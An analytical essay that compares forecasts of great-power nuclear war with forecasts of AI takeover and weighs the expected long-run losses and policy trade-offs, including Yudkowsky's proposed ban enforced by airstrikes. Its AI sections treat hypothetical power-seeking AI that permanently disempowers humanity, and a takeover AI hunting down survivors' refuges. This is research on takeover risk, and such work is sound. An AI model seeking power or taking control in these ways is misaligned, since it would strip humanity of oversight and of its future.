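The expected long-run loss from a nuclear war or an AI takeover depends on P, the probability that it happens, as well as on what would follow. Published estimates of P range from almost zero to more than 50%, but they often refer to different events. One forecaster may be thinking of a single bomb that kills 2,000 people, and another of a war that kills a billion.

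### From a single bomb to a world war

80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons* lists the estimates its author could find, all made since 2000, of the chance of some kind of nuclear attack or war. Most imply an annual risk of 0.25% to 2.5%, or a 20% to 80% chance this century.

Many of these estimates are extrapolations. Some of the figures come from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 89 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) and 80 experts made forecasts, debated them in teams and revised them. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*, the superforecasters gave a 4% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people in a single event by the end of 2030. 80,000 Hours converts this to 0.54% a year and assumes the annual risk stays constant, which gives 33%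 by 2100. The same method gives 37% for the nuclear experts' forecast, but only four of them answered the question.

80,000 Hours puts the chance of a war between great powers by 2050 at about 1 in 3, but such a war need not be nuclear. If one in five of these wars led to a large nuclear exchange (a figure invented for illustration), the chance of a great-power nuclear war by 2050 would be about 7%.

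In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median expert answered 5% and the median superforecaster 1%, while a sample of the American public answered 10%. The experts put the chance of China invading Taiwan by 2030 at 25%, and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe.

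Only some of these 5 percentage points are for great-power war. Respondents spread the risk fairly evenly over five conflicts: Russia and NATO, China and the United States, the Korean Peninsula, India and Pakistan, and Israel and Iran. If each had an equal share, the first two, which are the great-power wars, would account for 2 of the experts' 5 points. At the same annual risk, the chance of a great-power nuclear war by 2100 would be about 7% using the experts' estimate and about 1.5% using the superforecasters'. Ord's estimate of 5% for a full-scale nuclear war over 100 years lies between these figures, although a war could kill 10 million people without being full-scale.

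The 2022 tournament used a much higher threshold, which was nuclear weapons killing more than 10% of the world's people (about 800 million) within a five-year period. The superforecasters gave this a 4% chance of happening by 2100, and the nuclear experts gave it 8%.

These forecasts are hard to reconcile. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave a 1.8% chance of more than 800 million deaths by 2050. In 2024, the superforecasters in Williams and colleagues' study gave only a 1% chance of more than 10 million deaths by 2045, although a war is far more likely to kill 10 million people than 800 million. The tournament began a few months after Russia invaded Ukraine, which may explain part of the difference.

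Another method starts from the sizes of past wars. Statisticians often describe them with a power law, in which wars at least k times as deadly are k^α times as rare. The Second World War killed about 80 million people, so a war that killed 10% of people today would be about ten times as deadly. If a war at least as deadly as the Second World War happens once a century on average, the chance of one at least ten times as deadly by 2100 is about 21% if α is 0.5, 7% if α is 1, and 0.7% if α is 2. The answer depends almost entirely on α, and there have been too few enormous wars to measure α well at that scale. Past wars are also weak evidence about whether nuclear deterrence will hold.

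### Extinction and existential catastrophe from war

In the tournament, extinction meant a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. The superforecasters put the chance that nuclear weapons would cause this by 2100 at 0.074%, and the nuclear experts put it at 0.55%, about seven times as high. For a war that killed 10% of people, the experts' estimate was only twice the superforecasters'. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the two groups may have disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war.

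The estimate also depends on how researchers combine the forecasts. The 0.55% is the median of 13 experts' answers. 80,000 Hours also reports the geometric mean of their odds, which is 0.08%.

Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe of any kind from nuclear war at 0.1%. 80,000 Hours guesses about 0.01%, while David Denkenberger's 2018 estimate of 0.3% a year implies about 20% by 2100, which is 2,000 times as high. Most of that gap must come from disagreement about how likely a nuclear war is to do permanent damage, because even if war were certain, the risk could not reach 20% unless such wars often did permanent damage.

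### Forecasts since New START expired

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads. It expired in February 2026, after the forecasts above were made. The more worried experts in Williams and colleagues' study had already mentioned the weakening of arms control, so some of them may have expected the treaty to expire.

*Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 447 strategists and foresight specialists, conducted in November and December 2025, just before the treaty lapsed. More than 40% expected a world war in the next ten years, and 22% expected someone to use a nuclear weapon in that time, down from 48% a year earlier.

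These figures are shares of respondents, not probabilities. If all 447 people put the chance of a world war at 40%, none of them would expect one and the figure would be 0%, but if they all put it at 60%, the figure would be 100%. The sharp fall in a single year suggests that these opinions follow the news closely.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey of AI experts from May and June 2026, after the treaty expired. If AI progressed rapidly, their median estimate was a 15% chance that a catastrophe from any cause would kill more than 10% of people by 2100, and a 10% chance that a catastrophe related to AI would. Subtracting one median from the other gives a rough estimate of 5% for nuclear war, pandemics and everything else unrelated to AI. That is less than the 8% that nuclear experts gave for nuclear war alone in 2022, so the survey provides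 no evidence of a sharp rise in concern since the treaty expired. But the respondents were mostly experts on AI, and some may have counted a nuclear war that AI helped to start as an AI catastrophe.

### Estimates for AI

In 2020, Ord gave a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI over the next 100 years, 100 times his figure for nuclear war. A year later, Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* split the question into six steps. They included whether people would be able to build sufficiently capable AI by 2070 (65%) and whether AI systems seeking power would permanently disempower nearly everyone (40%). Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so he could multiply them:

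65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% = 5%

Carlsmith later raised his total to more than 10%. Both estimates came before ChatGPT and are now mainly of historical interest, although the steps in his argument still help show where two people disagree.

Surveys of AI researchers reach many more people. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 survey asked 2,778 researchers about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", as quoted in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* says newspapers reported the result as a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, but the question also covered outcomes that people would survive. Because it includes those outcomes, the question is one of the closest matches to a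 permanent AI takeover, although it would also cover permanent disempowerment by people using AI.

Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, and the typical answer was about 10%. He warns that the answers probably reflect the models' training data, which includes published surveys of experts, so they are not independent evidence.

A question's framing can also change how worried researchers appear. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that when a University College London team asked over 4,000 AI researchers what worried them, existential threats were not a main concern. This is consistent with the 5% figure, because someone can believe there is a 1 in 20 chance of disaster and still worry more about problems that are already happening.

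Forecasting panels give people more time to think. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave a 2.1% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of people within a five-year period before 2100, while the AI experts gave 12%. For human extinction caused by AI by 2100, the figures were 0.38% and 3%. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill more than 10% of people, but only a fifth as likely to cause extinction. This comparison is particularly useful because the same people answered both sets of questions.

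The survey of May and June 2026 drew on a panel of experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel as 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere. The survey asked them to imagine two kinds of AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, and the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of people by 2100. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks, and the median estimate of that chance was 10%.

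Other groups give much higher or lower figures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports forecasts from 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. The worried group, all experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. In February 2026, 59 attendees at a meeting of leaders in existential risk and AI safety gave a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%.

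Some individual researchers have given higher estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, thinks the chance of extinction within the next decade is more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50% with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These estimates show that some people close to the technology are very worried, but they don't show what a typical researcher thinks.

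### The estimates side by side

All the figures from groups are medians.

| Event | Chance | By | Date of estimate | Who made it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nuclear weapon kills over 1,000 people in one event | 4% | 2030 | 2022 | 37 superforecasters |
| War between great powers, nuclear or not | About 33% | 2050 | About 2024 | 80,000 Hours |
| Full-scale nuclear war | 5% | Next 100 years | 2020 | Ord |
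| Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million people | 5% / 1% | 2045 | 2024 | Williams and colleagues: 110 experts / 41 superforecasters |
| Nuclear weapons kill over 10% of people | 8% / 4% | 2100 | 2022 | 13 nuclear experts / 88 superforecasters |
| Nuclear weapons leave fewer than 5,000 people | 0.55% / 0.074% | 2100 | 2022 | The same two groups |
| Existential catastrophe from nuclear war | 0.1% | Next 100 years | 2020 | Ord |
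| AI kills over 10% of people | 12% / 2.1% | 2100 | 2022 | 30 AI experts / 88 superforecasters |
| AI kills over 10% of people | 10% if progress is rapid, 2% if slow | 2100 | 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute: panel of AI experts |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 3% / 0.38% | 2100 | 2022 | 29 AI experts / 88 superforecasters |
| AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment | 5% | No deadline | 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers |
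| AI permanently disempowers humanity, causing an existential catastrophe | 5%, later over 10% | 2070 | 2021 and 2022 | Carlsmith |
| Existential catastrophe from AI | 20% / 0.12% | 2100 | 2024 | Forecasting Research Institute: worried experts / sceptics, 22 people in all |
| Existential catastrophe from misaligned AI | 10% | Next 100 years | 2020 | Ord |

The AI researchers' 5% and the nuclear experts' 8% measure different things, so they don't show that nuclear war is the greater danger. The 8% is the chance of a terrible war from which humanity might recover (P), while the 5% covers only permanent outcomes (P × u). To compare the events themselves, we would need the chance that AI systems take control, whether or not people later win it back, which the surveys rarely cover.

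Deaths are an equally poor measure of takeover. In the 2022 tournament, an AI takeover that killed no one would not count as a catastrophe, but a plague that a terrorist designed with AI might, even if no AI system took control. The group of 22's definition of existential catastrophe also leaves out a future in which people live comfortably but have no power. It required either extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below 1 million, or its economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

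The word "catastrophic" can also mean something much milder. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030. The study's examples of such outcomes are more than 1 million deaths and more than $100 billion in financial losses.

### How good is the evidence?

No two great powers have ever fought a nuclear war, but that record rules out only very high levels of risk. If the risk is p every year, the chance of no such war in the 77 years since the first Soviet bomb test is (1 − p)⁷⁷, which falls below 5% only if p is above about 3.8%. At 3.8% a year, the chance of war before 2100 would be about 94%.

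Forecasters in the 2022 tournament disagreed about how to use this history. Most said that a nuclear catastrophe had never happened, while others counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two uses of nuclear weapons in 77 years. One team noted that such choices could change the estimate by a factor of ten or more.

Some forecasters also looked at near misses. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov suspected a false alarm and refused to report what appeared to be five incoming American missiles. If there have been ten such incidents and each had a 5% chance of starting a war, the chance of escaping all ten was about 60%. If each had a 20% chance, it was about 11%. Nobody knows whether 5% or 20% is closer to the truth, and governments may have kept other incidents secret.

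The historical record is even less useful for estimating the likelihood of AI takeover. Decades without a takeover are almost no evidence about future systems, because earlier systems were not capable of taking over.

The estimates also depend on who responds. Williams and colleagues emailed 514 nuclear experts and also advertised the study, and 110 people completed the first survey. Very few came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, although four of the five conflicts involve countries in those regions. People who choose to work on AI safety are likely to have already decided that AI is dangerous, which partly explains a high estimate from them.

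Superforecasters have less of this problem, but their record is mostly on questions with answers due within one to six months, and we do not know whether their skill carries over to forecasts for 2100. Their lower figures deserve some weight because these forecasters have shown that they can judge ordinary probabilities well, but we should not treat those figures as a correction of the experts' estimates.

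An estimate between 1% and 10% for a great-power nuclear war this century would be consistent with most of the surveys. Reasonable people could put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover almost anywhere from well below 1% to above 20%.

### Could AI progress make nuclear war more likely?

Owen Cotton-Barratt argues in *AI takeoff and nuclear war* that the risk of nuclear war will rise as AI begins to automate scientific research. He starts by asking why rational leaders would ever fight, a puzzle discussed by the political scientist James Fearon. War destroys things that both sides value, so some peaceful deal should always leave both better off.

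One reason AI could lead to war is that countries cannot trust each other to keep a deal. Today, a country that breaks its promises can expect its rivals to punish it later. But if AI let one country pull far ahead, that country might be able to take control of the world, and then nobody could punish it. Even if it sincerely promised not to, its rivals could not hold it to that promise. A country that was falling behind might therefore attack while it still could.

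Secrecy could also make war more likely. If technology changes quickly, governments will know less about what their rivals can do. A country with a powerful new weapon could try to win concessions by demonstrating it, but this would help its enemies copy it or prepare a defence, so the country might keep it secret. Each side might then think it was the stronger and refuse to compromise. A government might also attack because it wrongly believed that a rival was about to gain a decisive lead.

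Fearon's third reason for war is an issue the two sides cannot divide, such as whether anyone should build powerful AI at all. Cotton-Barratt thinks this is rarely a major cause of war. He worries more that leaders will make mistakes under stress in an unprecedented situation. Some leaders might want a war that harmed their own country, particularly if they expected AI to keep them in power without public support.

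AI could also make peace easier to keep by helping governments negotiate, or inspect weapons without revealing other secrets. Cotton-Barratt expects the danger to rise before governments trust such tools, so he favours developing them early, along with agreements to share the power that AI brings. He thinks a lasting slowdown in AI progress would help, but a temporary pause might make things worse if progress was faster afterwards or some countries continued in secret.

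He offers a simple reason for concern even if we have no idea whether AI will raise or lower the risk of nuclear war, though his argument does not produce a probability. Suppose AI is equally likely to multiply the risk by ten or divide it by ten. If the present risk is 0.1% a year, it will become either 1% or 0.01%, so the expected risk is about 0.5%, five times the present one.

AI might not have such a large effect, given the doubts that Rendall and colleagues raise about preventive war. But the argument is still a good reason not to treat the two probabilities as independent. The experts surveyed in 2026 thought an AI catastrophe was five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress, and if Cotton-Barratt is right, rapid progress would make nuclear war more likely too.

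The nuclear forecasts from the 2022 tournament may not fully include the effect of advanced AI on nuclear risk, which participants listed as an open question. Someone who now expects rapid AI progress and accepts Cotton-Barratt's argument should probably raise the probabilities of both nuclear war and AI takeover. Adding the two probabilities would count some disasters twice, because a nuclear war that began over AI could be included in both.

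## Does war's higher probability make up for its lower chance of being permanent?

A great-power nuclear war could be the greater long-run danger even if humanity would probably recover from it, but only if war is likely enough. How likely depends on u × f, the chance of permanence multiplied by the share of the future's value lost. War has the greater expected long-run loss when

P(war) ÷ P(takeover) > (u × f for takeover) ÷ (u × f for war)

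Suppose u × f is 0.9 for a takeover, because a takeover would nearly always be permanent and would destroy nearly everything of value. War is then the greater danger only if it is more than 9 times as likely as a takeover when its own u × f is 0.1, or more than 90 times as likely when its u × f is 0.01.

Some of these multiples are impossible, because no probability can exceed 100%. If takeover has a 10% chance of happening, the expected loss is 10% × 0.9 = 9% of the future's value. Even a certain war would have a smaller expected loss if its u × f was below 0.09. If war has to be 90 times as likely as takeover to match its expected loss, it cannot do so when the takeover risk is above about 1.1%.

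War may not be the more likely event. Ord gave a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war over the next century and a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI. Shulman and Thornley explain that he reached the 10% by multiplying together a 50% chance that human-level AI arrives by 2120 and a 20% risk of existential catastrophe if it does. On his figures, war is the less likely of the two, so its probability can't make up for its lower chance of being permanent.

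### How much of the future would a war cost?

The table below adds up four routes to permanent damage (extinction, failed rebuilding, a victor's lock-in and a higher risk of a later AI takeover) for three cases. Ord's estimates imply the figures for extinction and failed rebuilding, which are 1% each for a full-scale war. The inputs for the other two routes are invented. For lock-in, the war raises the chance of a permanent tyranny by 7 percentage points, and the tyranny destroys half of the future's value, which gives 3.5%. For AI, the war raises the chance of a later takeover from 10% to 15%, and 5 percentage points × 0.9 gives 4.5%.

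| Case | Extinction | Failed rebuilding | Lock-in | Later takeover | u × f for war | War must be this many times as likely as takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction only | 1% | none | none | none | 0.01 | 90 |
| Ord's recovery assumption | 1% | 1% | none | none | 0.02 | 45 |
| Substantial lock-in risk | 1% | 1% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 0.10 | 9 |

The extinction-only case suits someone who is confident that survivors would rebuild and that post-war politics would not matter in the long run. Even its 1% chance that a nuclear war causes extinction looks high for today's arsenals, given how many places would still have food. If the chance were 0.1%, war would have to be 900 times as likely as a takeover to pose the same risk of permanent catastrophe.

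Ord's figures imply that a tenth of full-scale wars would cause civilizational collapse. If half did, failed rebuilding would add 5 percentage points, instead of 1, to war's chance of being a permanent catastrophe. War would then have to be 15 times as likely as a takeover, instead of 45 times, to make up for its lower chance of being permanent.

In the scenario with a substantial lock-in risk, four fifths of the total comes from lock-in and later takeover, the two routes with the least evidence. The argument that war is a comparable long-run danger therefore depends more on who governs after the war and how they develop AI than on how much soot the fires produce.

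(These sums slightly overstate the cost of war, because AI would have ruined some of the same futures anyway. With a 10% takeover risk, the correction is about a tenth.)

### Which inputs could reverse the ranking?

The next table shows the takeover probability at which the two expected losses would be equal, for the range of war estimates that fits most of the surveys. For takeover, u × f is still 0.9.

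| Chance of a great-power nuclear war | Extinction only | Ord's recovery assumption | Substantial lock-in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.011% | 0.022% | 0.11% |
| 5% | 0.056% | 0.11% | 0.56% |
| 10% | 0.11% | 0.22% | 1.1% |

If the chance of takeover is above 1.1%, takeover is the greater long-run danger in every cell of the table. If the chance is 0.3%, war is the greater danger only when war is fairly likely and lock-in is a serious risk.

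With a 5% chance of war, Ord's recovery assumption and a 10% chance of takeover, the expected losses are 0.1% for war and 9% for takeover. If we change one input at a time from this starting point, only the takeover inputs can reverse the ranking. Making war certain raises its expected loss to 2%, and keeping its probability at 5% but assuming that every war destroys the whole future raises it to 5%, so both remain below 9%. The ranking reverses if the chance of takeover falls below 0.11%, or if u × f for takeover falls below 0.01.

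The gap would narrow if people could often reverse a takeover. If u × f for takeover was 0.2 instead of 0.9, war would have to be only 10 times as likely to match its expected loss under Ord's recovery assumption, and twice as likely with a substantial lock-in risk. But a 10% chance of such a takeover would still mean an expected loss of 2% of the future, compared with 0.5% for a 5% chance of war, even with the lock-in risk. War's expected loss would be larger only if takeover was also unlikely. For example, a 1% chance of takeover would mean an expected loss of 0.2%.

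Someone who thinks takeover very unlikely also has to lower their estimate of war's harm, because part of that harm is the added risk of a later takeover. In the lock-in case, the war raised the chance of a later takeover by half. If the chance without a war was only 0.5%, the same proportional increase would add 0.25 percentage points instead of 5. War's u × f would fall from 0.10 to about 0.057. With a 5% chance of war, the break-even chance of takeover would fall from 0.56% to about 0.31%.

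The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were close to the break-even point. They gave a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of the world's people by 2100, and a 0.38% chance that AI would cause extinction. If extinction were the only permanent harm AI could do, a war of that size would need a u × f of 0.38 ÷ 4 = 0.095 to match it. Their forecast of extinction from nuclear weapons accounts for about 0.019 of that 0.095. War would match AI only if failed rebuilding, lock-in and later AI risk together added about four times as much as extinction does. Counting AI takeovers that people survive would raise the required u × f.

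### What if present lives count for more?

These figures leave out people who die in a catastrophe from which humanity recovers. If we count deaths instead, the gap nearly disappears. A war that killed 5 billion people would cause as many expected deaths as a takeover that killed all 8 billion if the war were 1.6 times as likely. If half of takeovers killed everyone and the other half killed nobody, war would cause as many expected deaths even if it were slightly less likely than takeover.

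Governments value small changes in people's risk of death by estimating how much citizens would pay to reduce their own risk. They then compare that value with a policy's cost. Shulman and Thornley apply this method to nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. Using Ord's estimates, they put the combined risk at 17% or more over a century. By those estimates, an American alive today has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

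They propose a package of preventive measures costing less than $400 billion over a decade and assume it would lower the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting the benefit by 7% a year for ten years reduces it to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans already alive.

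The weakest input is the assumption that the package would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and to accept that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate. If the true figure were below about 0.06 points, the package would fail their most cautious test.

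This method makes nuclear war a higher priority than a long-run comparison does, because it counts a war's harm in full whether or not humanity recovers. Shulman and Thornley expect that a government that put overwhelming weight on future generations would move some money from nuclear risks to AI and pandemics. But they think this would reduce existential risk only slightly, since the best measures against AI disasters and pandemics already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. Governments can also afford to work on both dangers, since nuclear and AI measures would each cost at most about $10 billion of a roughly $320 billion package that goes mostly to preventing pandemics.

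Shulman and Thornley's analysis applies less to takeovers that people would survive, because it treats an existential catastrophe from AI as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would also have to put a price on the loss of political power, which people's willingness to pay for a lower risk of death does not measure.

Most people probably care about both the living and the future, so it helps to know how much weight on the future would decide the ranking. Let L be the value of the long-run future, measured in multiples of the lives of everyone alive today. Suppose that war has a 5% chance, kills five eighths of the world's people and has a u × f of 0.02. Takeover has a 1% chance, kills everyone half the time and has a u × f of 0.9. The total expected losses are

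war: 5% × (0.625 + 0.02L)

takeover: 1% × (0.5 + 0.9L)

The two risks are equally bad when L is about 3.3. Someone who thinks the whole future is worth ten times as much as everyone now alive should therefore rank the takeover as worse, although it is only a fifth as likely as the war, while someone who thinks the future is worth only twice as much should rank the war as worse.

People's answers to such questions are not very stable. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey that asked whether extinction would be uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that killed nearly everyone. Only 23% agreed at first. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to think about long-term consequences, and to 77% when they told them to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

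People who care about the future could also pay for measures that make war's damage less likely to be permanent. If Americans were willing to give $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where people could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild. Refuges would save few of the people alive today, but they would lower u for war. They would probably help much less against a takeover, because an AI system that controlled the world could search for them.

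### Is the long-run future worth that much?

The case for ranking dangers by permanence depends on humanity having a good and very long future if it avoids them. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who think existential risk is high have less reason to expect such a future.

He begins with a simple model, which he credits to Ord. Every century of human life has the same value v, and every century carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

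v × (1 − r) ÷ r

If r is 20%, the future is worth only four centuries, because humanity will probably not last long. If r is 0.1%, it is worth 999 centuries. Suppose one century of human life is roughly equal in value to the lives of everyone now alive. With a 20% risk, L is then 4, barely above the 3.3 at which the comparison between war and takeover in the example reverses. With a 0.1% risk, L is far above 3.3.

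The model also implies a limit on how much good anyone can do by reducing risk in a single century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of v, whether the risk was 20% or 2%. Saving humanity from one danger does not help for long if it faces an equal danger in every later century.

High risk in later centuries would also narrow the gap between war and takeover by making temporary losses more important. In this model, the next century holds a fraction r of the future's value. A war that halved that century's value would therefore destroy 10% of the future's value if r were 20%, but only 0.05% if r were 0.1%, even if humanity then recovered completely. Adding the 10% to Ord's 2% would bring war's u × f to about 0.12, and war would have to be only 7.5 times as likely as a takeover to match its expected loss.

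People who think present risk is high and the future is enormously valuable usually believe that humanity is passing through a short "time of perils". Thorstad shows that the value of reducing risk depends heavily on how long this period lasts. Suppose the risk is 20% a century during the dangerous period and 0.1% afterwards. If the period lasts two centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries of human life. If it lasts twenty centuries, the same cut is worth 0.4 of a century, because humanity will probably die out before the period ends.

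He examines three reasons to expect a short dangerous period and finds them weak. Humanity might become wiser, but nobody has explained how ordinary improvements in government would cut the risk by a factor of hundreds. Richer societies might spend more on safety, but governments may underspend on a benefit they share with the rest of the world and later generations. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but a superintelligent system that had taken over the Earth would probably not spare a colony on Mars.

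AI might end the dangerous period, for example by managing every later risk. Thorstad leaves out this reason, though it matters most here. Many people who fear a takeover also think that superintelligence under human control would make civilization safe for a very long time. If they are right, L could be enormous, and even a small chance of takeover would outweigh a much larger chance of war. If controlled superintelligence would not bring lasting safety, the billions of people a war could kill should count for far more in the comparison.

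### Should governments risk nuclear war to stop AI?

In March 2023, an open letter asked AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied in TIME that this was far too little. He expected that if anyone built a superhuman AI under present conditions, everyone on Earth would die. He called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of AI chips, other countries should be willing to destroy it by airstrike. He also wrote that nuclear-armed allies should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent such training.

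Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that Yudkowsky was asking people to fear a hypothetical danger more than the likelihood that his own proposals would cause a nuclear war. The headline goes further than his proposal, because accepting some risk of war is different from choosing one. But he did say that governments should give preventing extinction by AI priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange. Two days after his essay appeared, he added that he opposed using nuclear weapons first. He meant that countries should destroy a dangerous data centre with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened to retaliate with nuclear ones.

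Whether the ban makes sense depends on how much takeover risk it would remove and how much war risk it would add. The table shows how many percentage points of added war risk would cancel the benefit of removing a tenth of the takeover risk. The column for present lives assumes that every takeover kills 8 billion people and every war kills 5 billion.

| Takeover risk without the ban | Counting only present lives | Long-run loss, substantial lock-in risk | Long-run loss, Ord's recovery assumption |
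|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 16 points | 89 points | Even a certain war |
| 20% | 3.2 points | 18 points | 90 points |
| 1% | 0.16 points | 0.9 points | 4.5 points |

One commenter in an online discussion of the essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* thought the plan made sense for someone more than 99% sure of doom, but was "absolutely insane" for anyone who put the risk below 20%. The table doesn't support so sharp a line, because at 20% a ban that added one percentage point of war risk would be worth it in every column. But the commenter's judgement is sound if, as they believed, bombing Chinese data centres would probably start a nuclear war.

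The last column is also a reason to be cautious about the method, because it implies that a government facing a 20% takeover risk should accept up to 90 extra percentage points of nuclear war risk to cut that takeover risk by a tenth. Shulman and Thornley object for similar reasons to policies that rest on the overwhelming value of future generations. They argue that such policies would place extreme burdens on living people for tiny reductions in existential risk, and that no democratic government could keep its voters' support for them.

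Escalation is the most serious practical objection. Yudkowsky cites Israel's 1981 airstrike on an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor as a precedent, and a commenter added Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected nuclear site in Syria. Neither led to a full-scale war. But as another commenter pointed out, in both cases a nuclear power attacked a country without nuclear weapons. The two strikes are therefore weak evidence of how China or Russia would respond to an attack.

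Yudkowsky answers that countries should announce in advance exactly what they would attack. If Russia expected the others to back down and they did not, a war could start because both sides had misjudged each other. A clear threat might prevent that, and diplomacy and sanctions would presumably come before any strike. China might also come to fear advanced AI for its own sake and join the ban. These replies are reasonable if the great powers already agree about the danger, but much less convincing if a nuclear-armed country thinks the danger is an excuse to keep it weak.

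The ban would also have to last, since Yudkowsky thought that making superhuman AI safe could take at least 30 years. If enforcing the ban added 0.1% a year to the risk of nuclear war, the added risk would total about 3% after 30 years. That is nearly the table's limit on extra risk when the takeover risk is 20% and only present lives count.

The benefit is uncertain. Bombing one data centre would not stop people from training AI in secret or finding methods that needed fewer chips, and Yudkowsky himself wanted the legal limit on computing power to fall as training methods improved. If the ban delayed a takeover without making it less likely, governments would have accepted a greater danger of war for only a few more years of safety. The delay could also do harm. In a second discussion of the essay, also titled *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, a commenter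 who put the risk of ruin at about 1% feared that a ban would hold back medical research and lead to hundreds of millions of deaths. That number is a guess about treatments nobody has invented, but a full calculation would have to include some harm of this kind.

A strike would certainly kill people at the data centre, but it might not save anyone. If the conflict became a nuclear war, many of the people who starved would live in countries that had no part in the decision. Yudkowsky accepts that his proposal could kill people. He thinks all laws and treaties ultimately rest on force, and that people who propose them should say so. He distinguishes lawful force from private violence, which he does not support.

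Critics replied that the distinction does not settle the matter, because a treaty normally binds only the countries that sign it. Many people would see an attack on a country that never agreed to the ban as preventive war. Yudkowsky concedes that such a policy would be extraordinary and says he does not expect governments to adopt it.

### Treaties and threats of sabotage

More recent proposals try to slow AI development with less danger of war. Barnett and Scher, who work at the same institute as Yudkowsky, prefer an "Off Switch," their term for the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere if governments decide to. Countries would build it before they agreed that a halt was necessary, partly by monitoring the specialized chips that AI needs. Barnett and Scher rate the risks of loss of control and war as low in a world with such a halt.

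They compare it with a world in which countries slow each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025 as "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, but the threat is against AI projects instead of cities. For it to work, each country must be able to monitor its rivals' projects and damage them. Security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the AI, yet weak enough to let rival governments in. Barnett and Scher doubt that this balance would last, since AI might one day need fewer chips and become easier to hide.

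By their ratings, moving from today's light regulation to threats of sabotage would lower the risk of losing control but raise the risk of war. The net effect depends on the size of each change. Suppose the move cut the chance of takeover from 20% to 10% and raised the chance of a great-power nuclear war from 5% to 10%. It would prevent 800 million expected deaths from takeover and add 250 million from war. It would also reduce the expected long-run loss.

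If the move instead halved the chance of takeover from 2% to 1%, it would still reduce the expected long-run loss, but it would increase expected deaths. The expected loss from takeover would fall by 0.9% of the future's value, while the expected loss from war would rise by at most 0.5%, even with a substantial lock-in risk. The move would prevent 80 million expected deaths from takeover and add 250 million from war.

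A working treaty would avoid this choice by lowering both risks. Barnett and Scher admit it would be difficult to set up, and they rate the risk of war as low in a world where countries have already agreed to the treaty. If a nuclear-armed country refused to join, the others would have to decide whether to persuade it, pay it, threaten it, or let it continue.
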